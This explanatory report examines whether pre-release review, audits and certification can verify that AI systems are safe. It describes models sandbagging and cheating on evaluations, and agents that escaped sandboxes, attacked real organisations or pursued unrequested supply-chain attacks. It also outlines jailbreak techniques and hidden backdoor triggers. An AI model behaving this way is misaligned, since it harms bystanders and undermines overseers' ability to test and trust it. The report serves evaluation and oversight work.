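# Can pre-release review and certification verify that AI systems are safe and secure?

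## What a pre-release review is and what it has to show

A pre-release review examines a product before its maker offers it to users. It can end in approval, conditional approval or refusal. Regulators review new drugs and aircraft designs, independent laboratories review electrical goods, and companies that run app stores review software. A reviewer is a gatekeeper if products need its approval, in law or in practice, before they reach the public. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI systems get less rigorous outside examination than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They were concerned with frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time.

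Governments often start requiring pre-release review after a disaster. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a new liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. The company had reviewed the medicine before release, but for the wrong properties. Its laboratory checked flavour, appearance and fragrance, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI. Nobody checked whether the medicine was toxic, and it contained diethylene glycol, a poisonous antifreeze. More than 100 people died. The next year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug.

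### Certificates, declarations and licences

Most of the vocabulary comes from product standards. The broadest term is conformity assessment, which the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". Anyone can carry it out, including the maker. A written conclusion is called a declaration if it comes from the maker and a certification if it comes from an independent body. Neither gives the buyer a legal guarantee. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, say that a maker's declaration generally suits cases where a failure would do little harm, or where the authorities can punish the maker and get bad products off the market.

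EU law uses the term "conformity assessment" more narrowly. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines it as showing whether a "high-risk" AI system meets one particular set of requirements. The term does not cover a general-purpose model on its own. Makers may assess some products themselves, but other products need assessment by a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated for the job.

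A licence is a form of permission, and the US definition, in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, covers almost any permit, certificate, approval or registration from a government agency. Licensing includes the power to refuse, attach conditions and revoke. A certificate from an agency can therefore be a licence, while one from a private laboratory is only a well-informed opinion unless a law or a large customer requires it. This is why NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) described mandatory certification before release as "taking the form of licensing". NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, thought it impractical to require this of every AI system because AI was likely to end up in products of every kind.

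### Five steps and a coffee pot

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell its electric coffee pot to offices. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, sets safety requirements for products used at work and recognises private laboratories that can certify them. The pot goes through the same five steps at such a laboratory as a drug does at a regulator or an app does at an app store.

Someone must first decide what makers have to submit and which requirements it will be reviewed against. These decisions are easy to get wrong. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard meant to ensure electrical safety will fail if it covers the cord but ignores the heating element. Someone must also decide which variants need a fresh review. Presumably a pot with a new heating element does, but one that only comes in a new colour does not.

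The company then submits a few pots to the laboratory, with drawings and perhaps its own test results. From then on, the laboratory knows the product largely through what the company chose to send.

A laboratory may test a pot, which means measuring some characteristic, such as how hot the handle gets, by a set procedure. It may also inspect the design and apply professional judgement, or audit the factory's records. ISO/IEC treat approval as a separate step, in which someone weighs the evidence and decides whether the pot meets the requirements. The rules around that decision matter as much as the tests do. Under the 1938 drug law, as *Certified Safe* notes, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, so a slow review helped the applicant.

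The last step is checking after release, because the laboratory examined only a few pots and the company will make a hundred thousand. The certifier can buy pots from shops, test them, and suspend or withdraw its certificate if they fail. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent testing of children's products before sale, but Carnahan and Phelps describe that testing as one measure among several, alongside fines, import checks and recalls.

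Gatekeepers differ in what they examine and in what a favourable answer is worth:

| Gatekeeper | What it examines | What follows from a favourable answer |
|---|---|---|
| App store | Apps from outside developers | A place in the store |
| Agent-skill hub | Agent skills: downloadable instructions and code that extend what an AI agent can do | A place in the hub |
| Certification laboratory | Samples of a product, against a published standard | A certificate or safety mark |
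| Notified body | Products for which EU law demands an outside assessment | A certificate the maker needs for sale in the EU |
| Medical or aviation regulator | A drug, device or aircraft design, with test evidence | Legal permission to sell it |
| Government AI testing centre | Frontier models, often before release | Findings for the developer and the government |
| Private AI auditor | A developer's systems and practices, including confidential material | A report with a stated degree of confidence |

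The government centres include the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre. Neither these centres nor the private auditors can block a release unless a law or contract makes the release depend on their verdict.

Reviewers also vary in how deeply they are involved. An app store typically sees finished software. The US Federal Aviation Administration joins in while an aircraft is still a proposal, and works out with the manufacturer which ground and flight tests will show that the design is safe. Its approval then covers every plane built to that design. Accreditation bodies check whether private certifiers are themselves competent and impartial.

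### Why AI fits the procedure badly

An AI model lacks four properties that make a coffee pot easy to review: engineers chose every part of the pot, it has one job, it behaves much the same way every morning, and the pot sold in December is the same as the one the laboratory tested in June.

Developers train an AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well, and the weights then determine what it does. A reviewer can have the complete file of weights and still have nothing as readable as a wiring diagram. The developer may not know much more than the reviewer. A company cannot disclose an ability it has not noticed, and *Certified Safe* describes abilities that appeared in models suddenly, without anyone having predicted them.

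There is also no short list of uses to check. European law refers to a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider has in mind, and to "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Both are much easier to apply to a kitchen appliance than to a general-purpose model, which the European Commission's definitions describe as able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Certification Working Group, which brought together experts from universities, companies and non-profits, found a more basic gap. Its *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) reported that early AI management standards left open whether certification was supposed to achieve safety, efficiency or something else, and argued that governments had to settle this.

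A model's behaviour also depends on the input, sometimes on its exact wording. A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply when the same request is placed inside a story or a long technical document. An input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent is called a jailbreak. Testers can try millions of inputs, but users will still send some that were never tested.

AI systems also keep changing after they are reviewed. A developer can leave the weights alone but rewrite the standing instructions, loosen a filter, connect a new tool or send some users' questions to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and any of these changes may affect what the system can do or how often it fails. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, alters the weights as well. An accurate finding can therefore become misleading within days or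 weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching explicit conditions to every finding and letting it lapse when a condition is no longer met. EU law has a related idea, the "substantial modification", but it counts only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the original assessment, so the more broadly a provider plans, the fewer later changes can count.

### The model, the system and the product

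A reviewer also has to decide whether to review a model, a system or a product. The model is the trained set of weights. The system is the model plus the software around it, including instructions, filters, memory, tools and monitoring. The product is the system as customers get it, with a particular name, permissions and terms of use. The same model can be used in a homework helper and in an agent that runs commands on a company's servers, and the company selling either product may not have trained the model. EU law calls a firm that builds a model into its own system a downstream provider.

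Findings at one level do not carry over to the next. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do damage when it works through a long chain of tool calls. Conversely, strong controls in the system can keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe. They also warn that a company may run internal research models, previews for partners and special versions for particular customers, so a favourable report on its best-known product can be correct but give little information about the riskiest system it operates.

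This makes responsibility hard to assign. If a downstream product leaks private data, the fault may lie in the model, in the filter or in how someone combined them. The Certification Working Group found no well-developed scheme for deciding who is responsible for what across these layers, or whom a certifier should ask to support a given claim. By contrast, the company that puts its name on a coffee pot is responsible for the heating element, even if another company made it.

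### Four different questions

"Is it safe?" is too vague to test. In practice, reviewers of an AI system may be trying to answer any of four questions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

Reviewers use capability evaluations to test whether a model can do harm. These tests try to find the upper limit of what the model can do when a skilled tester pushes it, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or giving real help with a biological weapon.

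A pre-release review has to show whether a model will do harm unprompted. A model that can delete a customer's files may do so only when asked, or it may delete them while tidying up. Propensity evaluations test what a model tends to do when left to choose, including whether it deceives its user.

In a safeguard test, testers act as attackers and try to get past the filters and refusals meant to stop misuse of the model. The result matters most when the model has a dangerous ability.

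A review has to assess whether the system is secure against theft and tampering, which is ordinary information security with unusual stakes. Reviewers need to establish whether an intruder could steal the weights, corrupt the training data or alter the software before it reaches users.

A good answer to one question can be worthless without a good answer to another. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company with a well-defended public service and poorly defended weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the company's filters, so the filters' test results would hardly matter. Weak safeguards against misuse can be enough for a model with no dangerous abilities, though the model may still make serious mistakes.

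The four questions also omit harms that develop through people's relationships with AI systems, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine these too. Such harms can arise even when no one is misusing the system and no single answer looks alarming, so a test that scores answers one at a time may well miss them.

### Two ways to be wrong, and two reasons

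A gatekeeper can approve a product it should have refused (a false clearance) or refuse one it should have approved (a false rejection). Carpenter and Ting give an example of each in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), a study of drug approval. The painkiller Vioxx passed FDA review, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA scientist put the deaths at 27,000 to 55,000. The example of a false rejection is the beta-blocker alprenolol, a heart drug whose late arrival critics of the FDA blamed for more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call that figure plausible but note that no rigorous statistics supported it. The Vioxx estimate is probably better because people harmed by an approved drug have medical records that mention it, while most people harmed by a drug's absence don't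 know they were.

Tightening the standard trades one error for the other, but errors also depend on who applies. In Carpenter and Ting's model, the firm has a private estimate of its product's quality. It can run tests whose results both sides see, submit the product, or give up. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that fit their assumptions, that the regulator wants to approve only products with an expected quality of at least 0.41. One firm privately estimates its product's quality at 0.40 and another at 0.30, each with the confidence that ten earlier trials would give. Each runs one test and passes. The first firm's estimate rises to 5/11, or about 0.45, and the second's to 4/11, or about 0.36. The regulator should approve the first product and refuse the second, but it sees only that each passed one test. It can deter firms with the worst products, because they expect to fail, but it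 cannot reliably screen out products just below the standard.

Nobody in that example has lied, but the firm knows more than the reviewer, as AI developers generally do. When a developer misleads a reviewer, it may have made an honest mistake, such as testing an old version or overlooking an ability, or it may have hidden something, say by submitting a well-behaved version and releasing another. A careful second look will often catch a mistake, but concealment is harder to catch because the developer can prepare for the second look too. Unlike a coffee pot, an AI model may also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, even when its developer is honest.

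Brundage and colleagues distinguish error from deception in their scale of four assurance levels, where only the upper two are meant to deal with deliberate deception. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system and largely take the company's statements at face value. At the second, they spend months, read internal documents, interview staff and check that the model they tested is the one in use. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but the auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. The third level requires years of access to everything the company does, and the fourth adds tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible.

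## The tests and documents reviewers rely on

An auditor with a few weeks to examine one system usually tests the model from outside, by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), in most outside evaluations of frontier models the developer gives the evaluator a connection to some version of the model but little access to the company's own systems. Such tests can provide some evidence about what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold, but almost none about who could steal its weights or whether staff follow the company's published policies.

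### Testing what a model can do

A capability evaluation starts with a set of tasks. The simplest set is a long list of questions with known answers, which a program can score. This works for testing knowledge of virology, for example, but hacking is a practical skill, so evaluators build targets for the model to attack. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to find a string of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. A cyber range is a mock network in which an attacker has to complete many steps in order. UK AISI built two cyber ranges and tested seven models on them in early 2026.

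The evaluator then gives the model tools. A bare language model only produces text, so evaluators wrap it in software, called a scaffold, that lets it type commands, run programs and keep notes. In one of its cyber tests, UK AISI also gave the agents internet access, because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to take action against real people and organisations. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs the tests, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it had resumed most of its evaluations.

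The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's best performance. Testers rewrite the instructions, allow repeated attempts, give the model longer to work and sometimes train it further on similar tasks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' own policies, lists full elicitation among developers' stated intentions. How hard testers try matters a great deal. UK AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent could use changed both its measured ability and the apparent pace of progress at the frontier. A developer that wanted a reassuringly low score could therefore get one without falsifying anything, by using a mediocre scaffold and stopping early.

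Evaluators also need something to compare a score with. They often time human experts on the same tasks, which gives a rough scale. A model that reliably finishes tasks that take an expert ten minutes is less worrying than one that reliably finishes tasks that take a week. Evaluators also have to read the record of what the model did, because it may have reached the answer in a way the test's designers didn't intend, such as by finding the answer file. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. Depending on how evaluators score those runs, cheating can make a model look better at hacking than it is or hide what it could have done without cheating.

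A UK AISI test from the same month compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models on cyber tasks. The open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Measuring this gap helps in judging how long restricting a closed model can keep an ability from becoming widely available.

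"Passing" is a confusing word for these tests because the reassuring result is for the model to fail. A model that completes a simulated attack without cheating has shown that it is able to complete that attack. If it fails, the testers know only that they did not get it to succeed with the scaffold and budget they had.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ties the timing of tests to the type of capability, planned increases in model size and how easily a developer could reverse a release. The last factor is a reason to test open-weight models especially early and rigorously, because a developer cannot recall weights that others have copied.

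### Testing what a model chooses to do

In a propensity evaluation, the tester gives the model an ordinary job and an opportunity to misbehave. For example, the tester might ask the model to speed up a slow program and leave the password to a restricted server in a nearby file, without telling the model to use it. The tester runs the scenario hundreds of times and counts how often the model takes the password, then changes one detail at a time, such as a tighter deadline or a clearer prohibition, to see what makes the behaviour more or less common.

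In September 2026 UK AISI published a test of this type on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The simulations gave the model opportunities for supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that other people rely on to reach their systems. GPT-6 Astra carried out such activity without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This comparison is fairly robust because all the models faced the same simulations, so any oddities in the set-up affected all of them. It is harder to say how often the behaviour would occur in a real company's codebase.

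A low rate of misbehaviour in testing may still be too high in real use. If a model misbehaves in 1 run out of 1,000 and customers give it a million similar jobs a month, they should expect about a thousand incidents a month. Measured rates also depend on the scenarios that testers thought of, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use.

Tests of a model's capabilities and tests of its inclinations can overlap. UK AISI's incident with the internet connection happened during a routine cyber capability test, and its later investigation looked at why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. The evaluators had set out to measure skill, but they also learned about the model's inclinations, and the incident did some harm to bystanders.

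### Attacking the safeguards

Safeguard testers start with a list of requests the system should refuse, then try to get useful answers by disguising the requests, splitting them into innocent-looking pieces, or having a program generate thousands of variations and keep the ones that work best. A developer can help by switching off one layer of protection at a time, so that testers can check, for example, whether the filter on outgoing answers still catches the problem when the filter on incoming messages is off. Testers then record how many requests each attack works on, how much skill and time it took to find, and whether the answers would help a criminal, since some jailbreaks make the model's answers too incoherent to use.

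In February 2026 UK AISI described Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. A pass therefore means that a team of a certain skill failed to break the system in a certain number of hours, not that nobody can break it. Like the rating on a safe, it measures the effort a break-in takes, and that effort can fall sharply when someone publishes a better method.

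Safeguards on open-weight models need a different test, because the user controls the computer and can delete any filter. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. UK AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026. Removing the data was effective and selective, but the effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which anyone with the weights can do. Querying only the original model would not have revealed this.

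Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that reporting dangerous-capability scores only with safeguards on makes a model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak. Reviewers therefore need scores with the safeguards on and with them off.

### Checking the weights and the supply chain

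Much of the security review resembles a bank audit. Reviewers list who can access the weights, check whether the access logs would reveal a large transfer out of the company, and hire people to try to break in. To review the supply chain, they trace the outside code and data that went into the model and look for known vulnerabilities. They can also compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anything in the file changes. Matching hashes show that the model in use is the one the testers examined, but not whether it is safe.

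Backdoors are harder to test for. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it. Reviewers often rely on documents instead. Under China's national standard for generative AI, the assessor looks for a technical plan for detecting backdoors and for records showing that the company carried it out. A company with a poor detection method could meet this requirement if it kept good records.

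AI agents have made it necessary to also check whether a model can escape the environment where its developer keeps it. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its own research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The agent did not break out, but the sandbox leaked much more information than its builders wanted. When no agent escapes in a test like this, the result applies only to the agents and configuration tested, and both change often.

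### Auditing documents and practices

An audit checks a company's claims against the evidence. If the company states that it monitors its internal AI agents, an auditor can ask for the written policy, request logs from randomly chosen days, and interview the person who was supposed to read the alerts. The auditor can then plant bad behaviour and see whether it triggers an alert. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists codebases, logs and monitoring systems among the material that auditors need, and notes that access to technical information improves the audit but increases the risk of a leak.

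In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out an embedded assessment at Anthropic, in which an outsider gets access similar to an employee's. Charnock, Williams and colleagues call it the first such assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. That is a good result for three weeks of one person's work, and it suggests that a longer assessment would have found more.

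The second attempt came after OpenAI's internal agents escaped their sandbox during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI finding out what the agents had done. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

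A clean audit is evidence only that practice matched the claim during the audit period, in the records and systems the auditors saw. Audits can uncover things that no amount of querying would reveal, such as an alert that nobody reads. They don't establish whether the claim was worth making, since a company can fully keep a weak promise. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose making audits continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and the evaluator, rather than the company, controlling the text. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

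### What different levels of access can settle

Evaluators commonly talk of black-box access (they can only query the model), grey-box access (they can see or adjust some of its internals) and white-box access (they get everything). Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, include training data and development documents in white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues treat information as a separate matter, which seems more useful, because a developer can hand over a powerful version of the model with no explanation, or thick files with hardly any access. Black-box access also covers several quite different arrangements:

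| What the reviewer gets | What it can help to settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the product as customers get it | Whether known attacks get past the safeguards | Whether a poor answer reflects inability or a refusal |
| Queries with the safeguards off | Roughly how capable the model is underneath | Abilities that the testers' prompts did not bring out |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it refused, held back or misunderstood the task | Anything that influenced the model but that it did not write down |
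| Some internal signals, and the chance to fine-tune | A firmer upper limit on ability; dormant behaviours that queries miss | How the developer trained the model, and on what |
| Weights and training records | What went into the model, and how it responds to direct tampering | How the company uses the model, and what no current method can find |

For the second row, a developer may supply a "helpful-only" model, a version never trained to refuse requests. It may also switch off the separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. If it does neither, a reviewer testing for dangerous abilities mostly measures refusals.

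A model's written reasoning is easy to share and often helps explain a test result. If a model fails a chemistry task after writing that it should not answer, it may be withholding an ability, whereas a failure after pages of genuine confusion suggests that it lacks the ability.

The access listed further down the table lets reviewers examine the model's workings directly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a reviewer who sees those probabilities can estimate how likely a bad answer is before one appears. Fine-tuning can bring back behaviour that safety training had suppressed but not removed. With the full weights, testers can alter the model's internal activity while it runs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods exposed harmful behaviour that ordinary prompting missed.

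Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. A model's output probabilities can reveal its size and parts of its design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, sort the risks into seven categories, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that nobody remembers to revoke. Most of these risks look manageable. An evaluator can work on the developer's premises, or run approved operations on the weights through an interface without holding a copy.

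Access is less useful when evaluators have little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that outside evaluators of two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had about a week. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests but cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model while evaluators work on an old version.

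Evaluators sometimes have to accept the developer's word instead of getting access. In 2025 OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The attestation is better than nothing, and METR can cite it if it later proves false, but METR could not check it.

### A review with pass marks: China's standard

Few reviews of AI systems state in advance what score is good enough, but China's does. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It is aimed mainly at services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports their filing and registration with the authorities. Its drafters include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, so some of the companies that take the test helped to write it.

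The assessment requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Seventeen of these risks concern political and other prohibited content or discrimination, and each needs at least 50 questions. The other 14, such as disclosing trade secrets or damaging someone's reputation, need at least 20 each. The people building the bank can divide the remaining 870 or more questions among the risks as they choose. They must also build two smaller banks, one of questions the model must refuse and one of questions it must not, and update all three at least once a month.

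| Check | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Safety of answers, judged by software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

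The last row is useful because a chatbot that refused to discuss anything sensitive would do well on the first three checks. The standard therefore also includes questions about China's political system, history, religion and ethnic groups that the model has to answer. In a sample of 300 of these, it may refuse no more than 15, while it must refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions.

The 90% mark is part of the standard's main requirements. The sample sizes and the two refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference", so assessors have a method to follow, but not every number in it is binding.

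Training data must meet similar numerical thresholds. People must check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and find at least 96% acceptable. Software must check at least a tenth of all the data and find at least 98% acceptable. Before collecting data from a source, a company must check a sample, and it may not collect from that source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy" content.

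With fixed pass marks, two assessors can compare results, and a company knows what it has to achieve. But a model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, and an insult to someone's reputation counts as much as incitement to terrorism. The list of risks does not single out help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the abilities that Western evaluators spend much of their time on. The standard also suggests improving a model by training it against a bank of risky questions, and the test method does not require different questions for the final assessment. A company could therefore pass partly by training its model on the questions used to test it, although the monthly updates make that somewhat harder. Because the pass marks measure ordinary behaviour on known topics, they would not catch a rare, catastrophic failure.

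### Certificates for the organisation

A company may also advertise a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. To get the certificate, a company must show an outside auditor that it assesses the risks of its AI systems, gives named people responsibility for them, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The auditor checks this by reading documents and interviewing staff.

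Certification does not require any model to pass a test. The standard does not set a maximum jailbreak rate or a level of hacking skill above which a company must not release a model, and two companies with the same certificate may have very different models. For the coffee pot, a similar certificate would show that the factory keeps proper inspection records, but not whether the handle gets too hot.

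This kind of certificate is still useful, because a test result soon goes out of date, while a company with sound routines is more likely to test the next version too and to notice when something goes wrong. But "Certified to ISO/IEC 42001" on a product page can mislead buyers into thinking that somebody has checked the product. The Chinese assessment mixes the two approaches. Its assessors read policies and training records, but unlike the ISO certificate, it also requires them to question the model.

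### Putting the evidence together: the safety case

A reviewer may have capability scores, jailbreak reports and audit notes but no obvious way to reach a decision from them. A safety case is meant to supply the reasoning. UK AISI uses the term for a step-by-step argument that a system is safe to train or release in a specific setting. The developer normally writes it, and the reviewer checks the argument for flaws.

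Here is a small invented one, for a modest model that a company plans to offer as a chat service:

- Claim: a person with no hacking skills cannot use this model to break into a company's network.
- Argument: a break-in takes several steps in order. If the model cannot complete them in a mock network with weaker defences than a real one, it cannot complete them against a real company.
- Evidence: in 200 attempts with the safeguards off, the model never got beyond the third of ten steps, and two experts who read the records saw no near misses.
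- Weakest link: the assumption that those 200 attempts show the model at its best. A user with a better scaffold or a larger computing budget might get further.

A case written out like this is easier to challenge than a table of scores. A reviewer might notice that the claim is about a person using the model, while the evidence is about the model alone. Even an unskilled person could look up the fourth step and then let the model continue. The developer would need to run a trial with human volunteers or make a narrower claim.

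The case above is an inability argument, for which UK AISI published a template in November 2024, using cyberattacks as its example. This argument is becoming harder to make for the strongest models. In spring 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations in full, so the evidence line above would be false for GPT-5.5 on that simulation. OpenAI has to argue instead that its safeguards will stop misuse, or that defenders will gain more than attackers. UK AISI has also published an example of the safeguards argument. The weakest part of that argument is usually the risk of a jailbreak that no one has found yet, which makes it a less reassuring basis for release than a model's inability to do harm.

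### Gaps that UK AISI sees in current practice

UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, draws on three years of testing and identifies two connected gaps. Model capabilities have advanced faster than several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, and risks now emerge earlier, while a developer is still building the model. The institute wants new technical practices and controls to address these gaps and hopes they will later inform formal standards, but it is not asking for the power to impose them.

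UK AISI's other work in 2026 illustrates the first gap. It showed that computing caps distort capability scores, that models cheat on the tests, and that AISI's own test environment let agents reach real people. Shared guidance has only just begun to appear. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government AI institutes with ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. It completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). When the members met in Seoul that month, they were still discussing how to evaluate agents.

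The second gap is internal use, which is a problem for the whole idea of pre-release review. Developers use their newest models internally for research and writing code before any customer sees them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want outside evaluators to examine how developers monitor internal agents, how they limit what those agents can access, and how the model behaves throughout its development. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing, so a review timed for the launch would have come after the break-in.

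## What testing can prove in principle

Even if a review comes in time, the developer supplies everything the testers ask for, and nobody cheats, there are limits on what the testers can conclude. Some of these limits apply to any team with any realistic budget.

### A clean run of tests

Say the testers give a model n ordinary jobs and it never fails. Let p be its true chance of failing on any one job. Its chance of getting through one job is 1 − p, and if the jobs are independent, its chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot reject is the one where

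(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, then, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean trials, the testers can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. A heavily used model may need a much lower rate. To claim a rate below 1 in a million, the testers need three million clean trials, or about 340 years of running time if each job takes an agent an hour. A company could spread the work over many machines, but someone would still have to judge three million results correctly. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need about 4.7 million trials for the same claim.

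The rule assumes that the trials are independent and representative, and tests of AI systems often are neither. Ten rewordings of one question provide less evidence than ten independent trials, because a model that handles one of them will probably handle the rest. The test jobs should also match the mix of jobs that users will send, which nobody knows before release. A developer can estimate it from an earlier product's logs, but people find new uses for a more capable model.

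An attacker can deliberately choose inputs that the test sample doesn't represent. For example, a model might misbehave whenever its input contains one particular string of 12 lower-case letters. There are about 95 quadrillion such strings, so three million ordinary trials would almost certainly reveal no failures. The testers' claim of less than one failure in a million would be true for ordinary users, but someone who knew the string could make the model fail every time. Someone looking for a jailbreak doesn't know in advance which string will work, but needs to find only one and can then reuse it.

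### Screening many submissions

An app store or a hub for agent skills faces a different problem, because it has to sort thousands of products from strangers. Suppose it receives 10,000 submissions, 1% of them malicious, and its reviewers catch 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flag 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
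| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags, about 16%, are correct. If the store refused everything its reviewers flagged, it would turn away about five honest developers for every dishonest one. This happens even with careful reviewers, because harmless submissions are so much more common that a small error rate produces many false alarms. If 10% of submissions were malicious, about 68% of the same reviewers' flags would be correct.

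The review is still worth having because it reduces the malicious share from 1 in 100 submissions to about 1 in 1,900 cleared items. The store could also send the 590 flagged items to a second team that is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes. About 78% of the items flagged by both teams would then be malicious, but the second team would clear about five malicious items that the first had caught, doubling the number of false clearances. A real store could not fill in this table with confidence because nobody knows how many malicious items the reviewers missed.

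The table also assumes that each attacker tries once. Suppose one attacker submits 20 variants of the same malicious product, and each independently has a 5% chance of getting through. The chance that the reviewers catch all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% chance that at least one gets through. To keep this attacker's overall chance at 5%, the reviewers would have to catch about 99.7% of malicious submissions instead of 95%.

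Independence is a strong assumption here too, and when it fails, either the reviewers or the attacker can benefit. If all 20 variants share a telltale piece of code, reviewers who recognise it will catch every one. If the store explains each refusal, the attacker can learn from the explanations, and later variants will have a better than 5% chance of passing. Banning an attacker at the first refusal brings their overall chance of success back down to 5%, provided they can't open new accounts.

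Honest developers can benefit from repeated tries in the same way without meaning to. If a company keeps adjusting a model and rerunning a noisy safety test until the model passes, the pass may be partly luck and is weaker evidence than it looks. Reviewers would need to know about the earlier attempts to interpret the result.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor in some models that testers would not find, however patient they were.

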